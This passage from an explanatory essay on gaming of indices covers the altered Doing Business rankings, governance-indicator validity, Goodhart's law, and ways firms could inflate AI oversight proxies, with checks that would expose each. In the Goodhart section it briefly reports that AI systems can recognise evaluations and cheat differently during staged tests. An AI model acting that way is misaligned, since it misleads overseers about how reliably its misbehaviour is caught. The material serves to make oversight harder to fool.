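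The defence is fair, because oversight capacity differs from oversight achieved in the same way. But it also makes an index hard to refute, because its makers can blame any bad result on leaders who failed to use the capacity they had.

### How staff altered Doing Business

The World Bank's Doing Business report ranked 190 countries by how easy their regulations made it to run a company. Governments cared a great deal about their rank. According to Devex's *Data concerns reopen debate over World Bank Doing Business rankings*, seven years before the 2020 data scandal the Bank rejected an independent panel's recommendation to drop the ranking.

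In June 2020, members of the Doing Business team reported irregularities in the 2018 and 2020 editions. The World Bank hired the law firm WilmerHale to investigate, and Machen, Jones and colleagues (2021) describe the changes to the data in *Investigation of Data Irregularities in Doing Business 2018 and Doing Business 2020*. BloombergQuint's *World Bank Corrects Country Rankings After Probe of Altered Data* gives some of the corrected rankings.

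| Country and edition | What staff changed | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| China, 2018 | Three data points, on starting a business, legal rights and paying taxes | Ranked 78th instead of 85th |
| Saudi Arabia, 2020 | An extra point for legal rights, and less time needed to comply with value added tax | Overtook Jordan as the most improved economy |
| United Arab Emirates, 2020 | A matching tax change, because its tax system was similar | Slightly higher score, but still 16th |
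| Azerbaijan, 2020 | Reforms on three topics left out | Fell off the list of the ten most improved economies |

China had complained about its ranking for months while the Bank was negotiating a capital increase. China's score had improved, but similar countries had improved more, so the draft put it seven places lower than the year before. Staff first tried adding Hong Kong's data, which would have lifted China to 70th, but managers rejected that for political reasons. Another idea was to use the better of Beijing's and Shanghai's results instead of a weighted average, but that would have lifted competing countries too.

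According to Machen and colleagues, a few team leaders then looked for data points that were open to "reasonable question" and could be changed with the "least damage" elsewhere. A Chinese law on secured loans met both criteria, because experts disagreed about its effect and no other country had the same law. The three changes added nearly one point to China's score, enough to regain all seven places.

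The investigators concluded that pressure came from aides to the Bank's president, Jim Yong Kim, and from its chief executive, Kristalina Georgieva. They found no evidence that Kim directly ordered improper changes. Georgieva disagreed "fundamentally" with the findings about her role in a statement quoted in niepelt.ch's *World Bank Staff Boosted China and Saudi Arabia Rankings*.

An auditor who checked the Chinese law in isolation might well have accepted the new figure. The bias came from the team looking only for doubtful points that would raise one country's score. An oversight score depends on many judgments that could be biased in the same way, such as when a fault began, whether an effect counts as reversible, and whether a clerk's late correction was a success. If a firm scores 0.48 against a pass mark of 0.50, a few one-sided decisions could be enough for it to pass.

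### Why the Bank's controls failed

For *Data Integrity in the Production Process of the Doing Business Report* (World Bank, 2020), the Bank's auditors interviewed 15 members of the Doing Business team. Nine said they had been pressured, directly or indirectly, to manipulate data, and eight of the nine said they had done so. They had not reported it at the time because they feared retaliation.

The team had a three-step review for its data. By the time the draft went out for comment across the Bank, reviewers had missed a step for 37% of entries in the 2018 edition but only 0.05% in the 2020 edition. Staff still altered the 2020 edition, and some of the irregular figures had passed the review. Across three editions, the team made 112 changes after circulating its drafts, none with documented approval from senior management. The nine changes that lacked a sufficiently documented reason were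 the irregularities that staff later reported.

The Bank also sold advice to governments on reforms that could improve their results. Many employees saw this as a conflict of interest, and Machen and colleagues warned that it could look like payment for a better rank. A company that sells both an oversight score and help raising it would have the same conflict.

The investigators recommended keeping rankings inside the team until the report was final, having outsiders audit the data routinely, and considering the release of the underlying data to researchers. An auditor of oversight could similarly settle every disputed case before anyone calculates the total, and log each later change with its reason and its effect on the score.

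The World Bank (2021) ended Doing Business in September 2021 and promised a new approach. Its successor, Business Ready, first appeared in 2024 and covered 50 economies. It uses surveys of firms as well as expert answers, and it scores regulations, public services and how efficiently both work in practice separately, with no overall ranking. Dropping the ranking removes what governments were lobbying to improve, but it doesn't protect the underlying data. The staff who helped China had changed individual data points, not the formula that combined them.

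### Six governance scores or one?

Critics of the Worldwide Governance Indicators disputed what the scores mean. The economists Daniel Kaufmann and Aart Kraay and their colleagues combine surveys and expert ratings into six scores for each country: voice and accountability, political stability, government effectiveness, regulatory quality, rule of law, and control of corruption. In 2010, Laura Langbein and Stephen Knack analysed the relationships among the six scores and concluded that they appeared to measure the same broad concept. Melissa Thomas argued the same year that nobody had shown that the scores measured what their names suggested.

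Kaufmann and Kraay replied to the point about correlation by arguing that related aspects of government should move together. Accountability can reduce corruption, for example, and an effective government can regulate better. This is reasonable, but the correlations can't show whether it is right, because they would also be high if all six scores reflected a single quality, or if experts who think well of a country rated it generously on everything.

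A more practical test is whether the differences between a country's scores are larger than their measurement error. If two standardised scores correlate at *r*, and each has an error variance of *v* that is unrelated to the other's, the share of variation in their difference that is real is

1 − *v* / (1 − *r*)

With an error variance of 0.04, real differences account for 73% of the variance in the gap between the two scores when they correlate at 0.85, but only 20% when they correlate at 0.95. In the second case, the variation in the gap would be mostly noise, even though each score would be 96% reliable on its own.

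The same could happen to a profile of oversight measures. If one auditor rates a firm's latency, rollback and logs in a single afternoon, a good first impression could raise all three ratings, which would then contain little more information than one. Timing latency from payment records, testing rollback in a drill and having a different person examine the logs would make real differences easier to see.

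### Goodhart's law

The people producing the World Bank's scores changed the data, but it is more common for the people being scored to change their behaviour. Writing about monetary policy in 1975, the economist Charles Goodhart observed that a measure loses its value once people start aiming at it. *Escaping AI's Measurement Trap* (Gasser, Mayer-Schönberger and Marco, 2026) applies this to AI. One of its examples is Volkswagen, whose engineers wrote software that detected an emissions test and changed how the car ran during it.

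They argue that AI makes the problem worse because a model can adapt to a test without being instructed to, and because frontier models can sometimes recognise that they are being evaluated. This affects oversight scores mainly through staged tests in which an AI system tries to cheat. If the system behaves differently when it recognises the test, the rate at which its cheating is detected may not apply to ordinary work.

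A simple model shows how much harm gaming can do. Let a firm's score be its true capacity plus whatever it gains by gaming:

*S* = *C* + *G*

If every firm gains the same amount from cheating, all the scores are too high but the ranking doesn't change. If gains vary as much as capacity does and are unrelated to it, the score's correlation with capacity drops from 1 to 0.71. But the weakest firms have the most reason to cheat. If gains instead correlate with capacity at −0.6, the score's correlation falls to 0.45.

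### Improving each proxy on paper

Every oversight proxy can improve while the overseers' ability to stop a fraud stays the same.

| Proxy | How a firm could improve it on paper | What would expose this |
|---|---|---|
| Intervention latency | Start the clock when someone acknowledges an alert, and stop it when they close the ticket | Recalculate it from the first and last bad payments |
| Delay in the stop mechanism | Test it with one idle agent | Halt all the agents at a random, busy moment |
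| Rollback feasibility | Count only database records, and run the test just after a backup | Include money and emails, and let an outsider choose the time |
| Log availability | Record far more entries, and fill empty fields with "not applicable" | Time a reviewer answering a question about one payment |
| Override rate | Have clerks reject invoices over trivial formatting errors | Audit what the overrides prevented |
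| Reviewer hours | Put staff on the rota who spend the shift on other work | Compare the rota with activity in the payment system |
| Authority to halt | Grant the permission, then reprimand whoever uses it | Run an unannounced drill in which a halt has a real cost |
| Catch rate for seeded faults | Plant obvious faults, or reuse last month's | Have an outsider design new ones |
| Reported incidents | Narrow the definition of an incident, or look less hard | Audit a random sample of approved payments |

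Some of these can happen without dishonesty. An engineer may test the stop button on an idle agent because halting two hundred busy ones would annoy suppliers, and a manager may reuse seeded faults because writing new ones takes time.

Small distortions in several inputs can also combine into a large distortion of the score. The invoice firm's process score was 0.486, with *L* = 0.9, *D* = 0.6, *F* = 0.5 and *R* = 0.8. If easier seeded faults raise its measured *D* to 0.9, and counting only database records raises *R* to 1, the score becomes 0.9 × 0.9 × 1 = 0.81, although its clerks would still avert or undo fewer than half of the faults.

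Gasser and colleagues recommend using several metrics that constrain one another instead of a single score. This works best when gaming one metric worsens another. For example, latency can be paired with the share of needless halts. Log volume can be paired with the time a reviewer needs to find an answer, because a firm that adds needless entries to its logs makes answers harder to find.

They also list warning signs that a metric is decaying, including sudden jumps to near-perfect results, shrinking differences among the top performers, and gains on the metric without matching gains in real outcomes. An industry body would have reason to worry if every member's catch rate rose to 98% in a year while audits of approved payments kept finding as many errors as before.

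Gasser and colleagues' most concrete proposal is a sunset clause, under which a metric lapses unless someone revalidates it. For an oversight score, that could mean new drills each year, designed by people with no stake in the result. They say all metrics decay under enough pressure, but they don't estimate how fast, so the right interval is a guess. A year is probably too long if clerks can learn to recognise the seeded faults in a month.
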